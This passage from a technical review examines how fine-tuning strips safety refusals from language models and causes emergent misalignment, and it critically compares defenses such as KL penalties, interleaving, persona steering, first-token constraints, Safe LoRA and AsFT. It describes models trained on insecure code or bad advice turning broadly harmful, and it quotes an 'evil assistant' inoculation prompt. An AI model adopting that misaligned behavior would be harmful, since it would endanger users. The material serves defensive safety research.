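where ΔW is the change in the matrix, written as one long list of numbers, and R is a random projection that shortens the list to 4,096 numbers. They estimated F from 100 safe answers. The score is twice the approximate KL, computed in the shortened space. A few directions accounted for most of the curvature in F, as the theory requires.

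Under full fine-tuning, the score was higher for the two sets of bad advice than for the ordinary datasets. It did not identify the selected Alpaca examples, even though fine-tuning on them raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection may have added too much noise, or that Alpaca is too varied. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

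Computing the score also requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer can do it only after training. The score can help the developer decide which models to test most carefully, but it can't show in advance that a dataset is safe. It also doesn't show how the weights reached their final position. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ, because doing so for a large model takes too much computation, so the experiment can't distinguish steering by curvature from a first step that was already harmful.

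They write that every fine-tuning run increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs with Llama ended at 1.10, slightly below the original 1.11. LoRA alone isn't enough to protect a model, because the same math problems raised Qwen's rating to 3.63 with LoRA, more than with full fine-tuning.

### Recognition without refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful but no longer turns that representation into a refusal, which they call a failure of routing. To look for this failure, they converted the model's internal state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the safety-trained Llama model, the scores for refusal tokens rose through the later layers until they exceeded those for compliant tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliant scores rose earlier and higher.

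The researchers then copied internal states from the safety-trained model into the damaged one just before it began its answer. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9 percent of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. This result does little to locate the damage, because only a normalization and the output matrix come after the final layer, so copying its state transfers nearly the whole prediction wherever the damage occurred. The more useful finding is that copying had a larger effect in later layers than in earlier ones, which suggests that much of the harmful change accumulates late in the network.

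Their measurements of F seem to support the same conclusion. Safety training lowered the largest curvature on refusals about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for the same matrix in a test on science questions. The initial drop is hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' description of safety as a region of sharp curvature, although both groups found that a few directions dominate.

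Guo and colleagues' method of estimating F may explain much of this. They used the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is small whenever the model is already very likely to refuse. In the earlier one-weight model, the squared gradient is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. It is 0.000001 at p = 0.999 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. Curvature measured this way falls when a model learns to refuse and rises when it stops, whatever the cause. The rise in the final layer may therefore result from the lost refusals. It is still notable that the rise was concentrated there while the middle layers became flatter.

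Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also argue that fine-tuning displaces safety behavior without erasing it. They measured the losses of three chat models on harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 on other kinds of data. But if the loss fell by the same amount on every harmful example, the correlation would be exactly 1, even if the model had become more willing to help. The result shows that the order of the examples by loss stayed nearly the same, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the models recognized harm.

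If the routing account is correct, L2-SP restrains the layers that still detect harm just as much as the late layers where that detection stops affecting the response. A stricter limit on the late layers, like the per-layer caps of Gouk and colleagues, would be a more natural choice. Guo and colleagues instead tested LoRA and ASAM, a training method that favors weights where small changes barely raise the loss. In the versions with about 10,000 safety examples, ASAM lowered the rate of unsafe answers after 100 Alpaca examples from 59.6 to 42.1 percent for Llama and from 67.5 to 24.5 percent for Qwen. After 5,000 examples, the rates with ASAM were 49.4 percent for Llama and 34.2 percent for Qwen.

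The best evidence that the underlying knowledge survives is that refusals return quickly. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. So few examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, but they could teach it to refuse much more often in general. The unsafe-answer score can't rule this out, because a model that refused every request for help would also score zero. General ability stayed about the same on most of the benchmarks that Guo and colleagues used, but those benchmarks test knowledge and reading comprehension, so they might not detect an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

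## When the closest solution is broadly misaligned

A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data in at least two ways. It can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it can become harmful in general, which also produces bad medical advice. If becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change in weights, a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights favors that worse outcome.

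### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and others reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it harmful on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe the dataset as 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with code that contains undisclosed vulnerabilities. Betley and others asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

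About 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and later about 50 percent of GPT-4.1's, but only 4.7 percent of those from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational. The educational version suggests that insecure code alone isn't enough to cause the effect, and that it matters whether the user asked for it. In tests for lost refusals, the user asks for something harmful and the model complies, whereas in this test the user asks something harmless and the model may suggest self-harm.

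Very limited training can produce emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) credit Turner, Soligo and others with extending the effect to models as small as 0.5 billion parameters and to rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers. For example, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used rank-1 adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*.

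A rank-1 adapter adds b(a · x) to a matrix's output for an input x, where a and b are vectors. It can only shift the output along b, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches a. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 numbers to train. To change only medical answers, it would need an a that matches only medical inputs.

### Two ways to fit the same data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and others, 2026) compares general misalignment with misalignment in one domain. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, the general solution requires a parameter change with a smaller norm and is more stable. A KL penalty suppressed the general misbehavior, but the misbehavior returned after minimal training without the penalty. Drake and Eberstadt report that the paper also presents the general solution as having lower loss.

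A small example shows why the broad solution can be closer. Suppose fine-tuning adds w · x to a model's score for giving a harmful answer, where x represents the prompt. For medical prompts, x = (3, 1), where the 3 represents what all requests for advice have in common and the 1 represents what is specific to medicine. For other requests for advice, x = (3, 0). The model fits the training data when the score rises by 1 on medical prompts.

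| Change in weights | Score on medical prompts | Score on other prompts | Length of w | L2-SP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, w = (0.3, 0.1) | +1 | +0.9 | 0.32 | 0.05α |
| Narrow, w = (0, 1) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5α |

Both changes fit the data perfectly, but the L2-SP penalty is ten times larger for the narrow one. The broad change is the shortest that fits because it uses the large component that all requests share, while the narrow change can use only the small medical component.

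In this example, a stronger L2-SP penalty reduces broad misalignment only by reducing learning in the same proportion. If the loss is ½(1 − w · x)², the best w under L2-SP is (3, 1)/(10 + α). With α = 10, the score rises by 0.5 on medical prompts and 0.45 on the others. The harmful rise on the other prompts is 90 percent of the rise on medical prompts for every α.

Even without a penalty, gradient descent from w = 0 moves along (3, 1) and ends at the broad solution, so L2-SP doesn't create the preference for it. This fits the earlier comparison between short training runs and L2-SP, since both favor solutions near the starting point.

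Changing the training schedule doesn't seem to lead to a narrower solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better general alignment. The differences were small and shrank as the number of test answers grew. In most of their experiments, general misalignment increased as the training loss fell, so stopping early would reduce misalignment, but the model would also learn less of the task.

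### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt ran the most direct test of L2-SP. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with the penalty λ‖θ − θ0‖², which equals L2-SP with α = 2λ. The rates of misaligned answers were 0.12, 0.75, 0.62 and 1.12 percent for λ = 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, respectively. The strongest penalty clearly affected the model, because it cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9 percent to zero and raised the share of coherent answers from 59 to 99 percent.

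Of the 800 answers in each setting, 1, 6, 5 and 9 were misaligned. The gap between 1 and 9 is in the direction that the norm argument predicts, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 50. But each setting had only one training run, and models that Drake and Eberstadt trained on good medical advice also gave about 1 percent misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt reasonably treat all four rates as background noise.

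The test provides little evidence about how L2-SP would affect a model that does become broadly misaligned. Full fine-tuning on insecure code didn't make this model broadly misaligned, so there was almost no misalignment for the penalty to preserve or remove. At the highest penalty strength, the model didn't learn the insecure code, so it wasn't a solution that fit the data. A dataset of bad medical advice would have been a better choice, since full fine-tuning on it made about 22 percent of the same model's answers misaligned, but Drake and Eberstadt didn't combine it with L2-SP.

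Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning gives some indirect support to the idea that restricting the update can favor the broad solution. On insecure code, LoRA at rank 32 gave 3.4 percent misaligned answers and full fine-tuning gave 0.3 percent. The rate also fell as the LoRA rank rose, from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. They suggest that a low-rank update, unlike a larger one, has too little capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so training amplifies a general tendency toward harm already in the model.

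But the rank of an update doesn't measure how far it moves the weights. The pattern also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, which stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank. The low learning rate may be part of the reason, since Kaczér and colleagues got 4.0 percent from a 7-billion-parameter model on the same data with a learning rate ten times as high. Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably prevent the effect either. Drake and Eberstadt note that Wang and others had earlier found that full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o.

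### Other measures of distance

Whether the penalty favors the broad solution depends on how it measures distance. In the example with two kinds of prompt, suppose again that the score is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. A Fisher matrix computed on the non-medical requests is then diag(9, 0). The EWC penalty is (α/2) · 9 · 0.3², or about 0.4α, for the broad change and zero for the narrow one. EWC would therefore favor the narrow solution, while L2-SP favors the broad one.

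That works only because the Fisher matrix came from prompts outside the training domain. The full Fisher formula gives 0.5 nats for either change when it is computed on medical prompts, because both changes raise the medical score by 1. A KL penalty on the same prompts also restrains both solutions equally, however much one of them affects the rest of the model's behavior.

Kaczér and colleagues tested LDIFS, a method that penalizes changes in activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. The penalty is based on the squared Euclidean distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the training data, measured at every fifth layer. It had little effect on misalignment. After training on bad legal advice, 26.8 percent of answers were misaligned with the strongest penalty, compared with 25.3 percent without it, and the other datasets gave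 similar results.

This probably happened more because the penalty was weak than because measuring activations is a flawed approach. At strengths from 0.01 to 1, LDIFS also had almost no effect on how well the model learned the harmful task. A penalty strong enough to hold the activations in place should have made that task harder to learn. A fair test would have raised the strength until learning suffered, then checked whether general misalignment fell faster than learning did.

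### Data without a harmful trait

Broad misalignment seems to require something objectionable in the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used eight open models to compare harmful datasets with controls that had the same prompts but good answers. The controls produced almost no misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues found misalignment rates of at most 1.3 percent with the harmless versions of their four datasets, and between 4.0 and 26.3 percent with the harmful versions.

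The results were less clear with human-written data. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry questions from a public forum, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. This doesn't contradict the other controls, since popular answers may still be curt or careless, but it suggests that data can contain an unwanted trait that nobody put there deliberately.

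The norm argument also applies to harmless traits. Any feature of the training answers can spread to other prompts if the smallest weight change that produces it uses something many prompts share. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a study in which training on outdated bird names caused unexpected shifts in the identity a model adopted. The company with the internal documents has more reason to worry about lost refusals than about emergent misalignment, because its documents contain no harmful advice. That would change if they included material such as scripts for misleading customers about refunds.

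The example also predicts that misalignment should be strongest on prompts that resemble the training data, because the unwanted score rises with the overlap between prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts got less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They grouped the prompts into bins and reported the best layer, so distance would probably predict the answer to a single prompt less well.

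Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. The direction in which fine-tuning shifted the activations also depended on format. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. There may therefore be several broadly misaligned solutions, and a defense that blocks one won't necessarily block the others.

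### Five defenses during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment while still letting the model learn. They used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Besides LDIFS, they tested four methods:

- A KL penalty with strength 0.1 pulled the model toward its original outputs on the training data.
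- Persona-vector steering added a vector associated with evil answers to the model's activations during training and removed it afterward.
- Inoculation prompting trained the model with the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant" and tested it without that prompt.
- Interleaving mixed in harmless general examples, equal to 5 percent of the training data.

They also tried an improved form of interleaving that selects examples by scoring how much higher each one's loss is under misaligned models than under the aligned model, as a fraction of the aligned model's loss. For example, a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned model gives a score of 0.5. The highest-scoring examples tend to be refusals, which made the model's answers less coherent, so the method filters them out. The misaligned models used for scoring had never been trained on the dataset being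 defended against.

The first three columns of numbers are averages over the four harmful datasets. In-domain misalignment measures how well the model learned the harmful task. A method that lowers it may also interfere with legitimate learning, so the last two columns show exact-match scores on an unusual arithmetic task and on reading questions in Faroese.

| Method | General misalignment (%) | Incoherent general answers (%) | In-domain misalignment (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Faroese (%) |
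|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No defense | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Activation distance (LDIFS) | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 39.5 |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 34.9 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 40.9 |
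| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 40.3 |

Interleaving selected examples gave the best balance, removing about 95 percent of the general misalignment without reducing what the model learned. In the two-prompt example, this is like adding non-medical prompts to the training data and requiring their score to stay at zero. The broad change is still shorter, but it no longer fits the data.

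The ranking partly depends on model size. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, general misalignment averaged 30.3 percent without a defense, 4.5 percent with selected examples, 2.8 percent with the KL penalty and 0.6 percent with persona-vector steering. Inoculation prompting improved to 4.5 percent. Raising the share of selected examples to 50 percent lowered misalignment to about 0.3 percent but made the training run longer. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

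Persona-vector steering works because the added vector already makes harmful answers more likely during training, so the weights need to change less to produce them. Drake and Eberstadt found the reverse effect when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the harmful direction during training on bad medical advice. The weights had to compensate for the steering, and misalignment rose from 24.2 to 49.7 percent. Steering in random directions did not increase misalignment.

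The method failed badly in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose from 66 to 91 percent without a defense but fell to 38 percent with the vector at the strength used above. Interleaving and inoculation prompting matched the undefended result, and the KL penalty reached 88 percent.

### Why the KL penalty blocked the arithmetic task

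The arithmetic task changes the meaning of familiar operators. Its simplest altered version swaps plus and times, so the correct answer to 4 + 2 is 8. The original model assigns almost all its probability to 6, so every step toward 8 increases the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original. With the KL penalty, the fine-tuned model scored zero on this version, the same as before training. On ordinary arithmetic, where the original model already gave reasonable answers, the penalized model scored 48.2 percent, compared with 37.0 percent for undefended fine-tuning.

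But a strength of 0.1 seems too low to explain a complete failure. With a forward KL, the best prediction for a token would give the new answer a probability of about 91 percent. With a reverse KL, it would still give the new answer about 69 percent, even if the reference model gave it a chance of one in a million. One possible cause is that the program averages the training loss over the tokens of an answer but sums the KL, which would make a strength of 0.1 act like 5 on a 50-token answer. The best prediction under a forward KL would then give the new answer only 17 percent.

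The Faroese questions didn't cause the same problem, although the original model also scored zero on them. Their answers are phrases from a given passage, which are probably much more likely under the original model than 4 + 2 = 8. A score of zero therefore doesn't indicate how much a KL penalty will interfere with learning a task. A developer could estimate this by computing the original model's average loss on the training answers. If the loss is very high, the penalty will probably interfere.

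The KL penalty cut general misalignment by 92 percent but in-domain misalignment by only 46 percent. This gap is surprising because the penalty used only the training data, where broad and narrow solutions can look the same. The scoring threshold may explain part of the gap. Harmful tendencies are usually weaker outside the training domain, so reducing them moderately can move many out-of-domain answers above the misalignment cutoff of 30, while more in-domain answers remain below it.

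The penalty reduced general misalignment more selectively on some datasets than on others. With insecure code, a strength of 0.03 lowered general misalignment from 4.0 to 0.5 percent and kept nearly all of the in-domain effect. With legal advice, the same strength left general misalignment at 18.4 percent, and a strength of 0.1 removed most of it but also removed more than half of the in-domain effect.

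A KL penalty on general prompts might avoid the conflict, since it would oppose the spread of harmful answers while still letting the model learn that 4 + 2 = 8. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test this. Colasurdo and colleagues had encouraging results with a KL penalty on general English text, but they didn't test for misalignment.

### Why the misalignment can return

A penalty keeps a model away from the broad solution only while the loss includes that penalty. Suppose that in the two-prompt example, a penalty on other requests has produced the narrow change (0, 0.6). The model has learned 60 percent of the medical task, and the score on other requests hasn't changed. If training continues on the medical data without the penalty, the loss again falls fastest along (3, 1). Closing the remaining gap of 0.4 in that direction adds (0.12, 0.04) to w, which raises the score on other requests by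 0.36. This second change has length 0.13, about a fifth the length of the narrow change.

This would explain why Soligo, Turner and others saw the misalignment return so quickly. Adding L2-SP at that stage could make the problem worse. Even if the narrow model fit the data perfectly, a mild penalty would move w from (0, 1) toward (0.3, 0.1), because shortening w reduces the penalty and barely changes the training loss.

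The broad solution may not be very permanent either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length explained much of why a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. With answer lengths equalized, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the same models. Someone who fine-tunes in several stages should therefore keep the penalty or the interleaved examples in every stage that uses similar data, and retest the model on unrelated questions after each one.

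## Protecting one chosen behavior during fine-tuning

A company that mainly wants its assistant to keep refusing dangerous requests can limit how much fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of each answer, the answers to selected prompts, or the weights along certain directions, without constraining every weight or output. After fine-tuning, it can also move the weights partway back toward those of the aligned model. These methods guard against losing the refusals by accident. Someone who holds the weights and wants harmful answers can skip them, although a company that fine-tunes models for its customers can enforce them.

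### Limiting change in the first few tokens

Because refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a loss that limits change mainly in the opening tokens. For the token y at position t of a training answer, the loss is

−(2/β_t) · ln σ(β_t · ln(π(y)/π0(y))),

where π(y) is the token's probability under the model in training, π0(y) is its probability under a frozen copy of the aligned model, and σ is the logistic function. The formula resembles the DPO loss, but it uses one answer instead of two and has a separate strength β_t for each position.

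Let r be the ratio π(y)/π0(y). The gradient of this loss is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

2/(1 + r^β_t).

At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more probable, the factor shrinks. Once the token is ten times as probable as at the start, the factor is 0.89 for β = 0.1, 0.48 for β = 0.5 and 0.02 for β = 2. With β close to zero, the method is nearly the same as ordinary fine-tuning. With a very large β, a token stops contributing as soon as it is more probable than under the aligned model.

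Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The method needs a frozen copy of the aligned model, but not the base weights, safety data or a classifier. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless tasks. The original model gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of the 330 test requests.

| Task | Harmful answers, ordinary (%) | Harmful answers, constrained (%) | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
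|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| SQL queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school math | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The method prevented most of the damage on the first two tasks with little loss of accuracy. On math, where there was hardly any damage to prevent, the model's accuracy improved about a quarter less than with ordinary fine-tuning. A second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, gave at most 2.9 percent harmful answers on these tasks even without protection, so its results provide little evidence about whether the method works.

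The loss covers only the training answers, not the model's responses to harmful requests. It protects refusals by weakening the push toward new ways of opening an answer, such as "1.", that would otherwise spread to harmful prompts. The factor that scales down this push never reaches zero, so a long enough run can still change the openings substantially.

It also preserves the aligned model's existing weakness. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama model continued with harmful content 42.1 percent of the time. They lowered this to 2.8 percent with extra safety training on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. A developer could do this training before fine-tuning, but on its own it made the model only slightly more resistant to damage from fine-tuning on harmless data.

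Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, penalize squared changes in the model's scores for tokens common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", at every position in the training data. After LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 23.7 percent of test requests without the penalty and 2.9 percent with it. In separate runs on commonsense questions, average accuracy was 66.8 percent without the penalty and 67.8 percent with it.

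Keeping a token's score fixed doesn't keep its probability fixed, because softmax computes that probability from every token's score. Suppose a refusal starts with "I", which has a score of 5, and the only alternative is "1", with a score of 2. The model starts with "I" about 95 percent of the time. If fine-tuning raises the score of "1" to 8, the probability of "I" falls to about 5 percent, but a penalty on changes to the score of "I" is still zero.

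### Preserving answers to chosen prompts

A developer who can write harmful prompts can protect the responses to them directly by adding a separate KL term to the fine-tuning loss:

J(θ) + β · E[KL(reference‖fine-tuned)],

where E is an average over the safety prompts only. *Gradient Surgery* uses a penalty of this kind. The reference model can write the answers itself, so the developer needs only the prompts.

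Springer and colleagues give a reason for using the forward KL. If the aligned model's answers are exactly the ones the developer wants, the damage from fine-tuning is the average fall in the log-probability of those answers, E[ln π0(y) − ln π(y)], which is the forward KL by definition.

Averaging the penalty over only safety prompts makes it much larger when the model loses its refusals. In the earlier example, where the model lost its refusal on one prompt in a thousand, the penalty with β = 0.05 was only about 0.0002. If the model loses its refusals just as badly on every prompt in a separate safety set, the penalty with the same β is 0.225.

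The developer still has to choose prompts that represent what users will ask, since the protection may not carry over to different wording, as in Scholz and colleagues' translation experiments. The set should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Otherwise the penalty could stay low even if the model began refusing such requests.

### Stronger penalties on risky batches

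*Learning to Stay Safe* computes the KL on the training prompts instead and changes its strength according to how harmful each batch seems. With s as a risk score between 0 and 1, the loss is

(1 − β) · (ordinary fine-tuning loss) + β · KL(fine-tuned‖reference),

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s.

With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, the model trains almost normally on a batch with s = 0, but on a batch with s = 1 the KL term has nine times the weight of the loss on the training answers.

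A simple classifier can compute the risk score from the model's internal state just before the model answers. This classifier needs labeled harmful and harmless prompts, and it gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one more than 90 percent of the time. A separate language model can instead produce the score by rating the answers, but this takes more computation.

Without protection, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 96.9 percent of harmful requests after 20 passes over 300 harmful examples. It complied with 4.3 percent when trained with the constrained first-token loss and 3.7 percent with the adaptive penalty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also complied with 96.9 percent without protection, compared with 13.7 percent with the first-token loss and 5.7 percent with the adaptive penalty. In separate runs on Alpaca with 1 percent harmful examples, Llama's win rate, a measure of answer quality,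 was 0.80 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.77 with the first-token loss and 0.79 with the adaptive penalty.

This protects well when some of the training data is harmful, but the company's documents are harmless, so the risk score would stay low throughout training and the penalty would stay near β_min. The lists and math problems that removed refusals in He and colleagues' experiments would probably look safe to the classifier as well. Conversely, a security firm's malware reports might wrongly get high risk scores, and the penalty would then keep the model from learning them.

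### Projecting the update onto the alignment direction

Many developers release both a base model and an aligned version, and the difference between their weights shows what post-training changed. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to edit a LoRA update after training. It needs both sets of weights but no safety data or further training.

A small example shows what a projection does. Suppose a layer has two weights and alignment moved them by d = (3, 4). Fine-tuning then moves them by Δ = (2, 1). The part of Δ that lies along d is

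(Δ · d/‖d‖²) · d = (10/25) · (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6).

Projecting the update onto d keeps (1.2, 1.6) and removes the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to d. The cosine between the original update and the kept part is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

Safe LoRA applies the same idea to each weight matrix:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get the alignment matrix V.
2. Multiply the LoRA update ΔW by C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.
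3. If the cosine between ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave it alone.

In the two-weight example, a threshold of 0.95 would trigger the projection, but 0.8 would not. The paper reports that projecting about 11 percent of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a good balance of safety and usefulness.

In the exact formula, if V is a square matrix with an inverse, C simplifies to the identity matrix and the projection removes nothing. The paper nevertheless reports that the exact version worked, with a harmfulness rating of 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5 after training on 100 harmful examples. Either V had no usable inverse or the computation departed from the formula, perhaps through rounding errors.

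The paper also offers a faster version, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It scored slightly better, at 1.06, and was rated 6.34 out of 10 for general conversation, against 5.96 for the exact version. This C multiplies the update by a different factor in each direction and is not a true projection. The factors add up to ‖V‖, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ‖V‖ = 4, the average factor is about 0.001. The edited layer would lose nearly all of its update unless the update followed the few directions that alignment changed most. This version of Safe LoRA may therefore work mostly by resetting selected layers to their aligned weights.

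### Penalizing movement away from the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, apply the restriction during training instead. They split each update into a part along the alignment direction and a part at right angles to it, and add the penalty

λ · ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and C is the projection onto the alignment direction. In the two-weight example, the penalty falls only on (0.8, −0.6), which has a squared length of 1, so it equals λ. L2-SP would penalize the whole update, which has a squared length of 5.

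Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10 percent of them harmful. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers, followed by the task score.

| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 48.0 / 94.5 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| News topics | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| Grade-school math | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
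| General instructions | 20.4 / 49.8 | 5.2 / 54.7 | 3.2 / 58.9 |

AsFT gave the fewest harmful answers on all four tasks, and its task scores were close to or above those of ordinary LoRA. The test closest to the company's situation used news data with no harmful examples. In that test, the rate of harmful answers was already only 2.4 percent with ordinary LoRA, which left little room for improvement, and it was 1.6 percent with AsFT. AsFT's accuracy started to fall when λ exceeded 10.

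The method can also run without the base weights. The developer instead fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data to find the directions to avoid. Across five sizes of the news dataset, this variant lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 14.8 percent to about 9 percent, while the standard method lowered it to 3.2 percent.

Yang and colleagues attribute the success of AsFT to a "narrow safety basin", a region where the model can safely move far along the alignment direction but not far across it. They found that harmful updates were almost at right angles to that direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006. But random updates were also nearly at right angles to it, with a cosine of about 0.0085, which puts less than 0.01 percent of their squared length along it. In a space with this many dimensions, almost every update is nearly at right angles to any given direction.

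Penalizing all movement at right angles to a single direction is therefore almost the same as L2-SP toward the aligned model, with α = 2λ. The same is true with Safe LoRA's fast formula, because its C is close to zero in most directions. Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing only movement along the alignment direction, and it did not reduce harmful answers. This result fits their explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that this penalty affected almost none of the update. Their six baselines did not include plain L2-SP, which would have been the most useful comparison.

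Projections also ignore whether the model moves forward or backward along the protected direction. In the small example, the update (−3, −4) would return the layer to its base weights and undo its alignment completely. Safe LoRA would keep the whole update, and the AsFT penalty would be zero. Separating safety from useful learning may also sometimes be impossible. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites evidence that the two overlap substantially in both weights and activations. Removing the directions that matter for safety would then remove some of what the model learned for its new task.

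The way researchers score harmful answers can distort these comparisons. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, labeled many of these answers unsafe. Two of the four tasks in the AsFT table also train the model to give short labels. Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as a second judge to check their results, so that check could have the same problem.

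### Moving partway back after training

Averaging a model's old and new weights, also called interpolation, reduced forgetting in Lin and colleagues' experiments. It can also restore refusals when the old weights are those of the aligned model, and it needs only the two sets of weights. Here w is again the fraction of the fine-tuning change that the model keeps. Farn, Su and colleagues tested the method in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) on models they had fine-tuned with LoRA on harmless data. They tried nine values of w from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best validation score on the new task. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave harmful answers to 1.2 percent of the test requests before fine-tuning.

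| Task | Harmful answers, fine-tuned (%) | Harmful answers, interpolated (%) | Task score, fine-tuned | Task score, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 4.1 | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Code | 11.7 | 4.3 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Tool use | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.899 | 0.927 |

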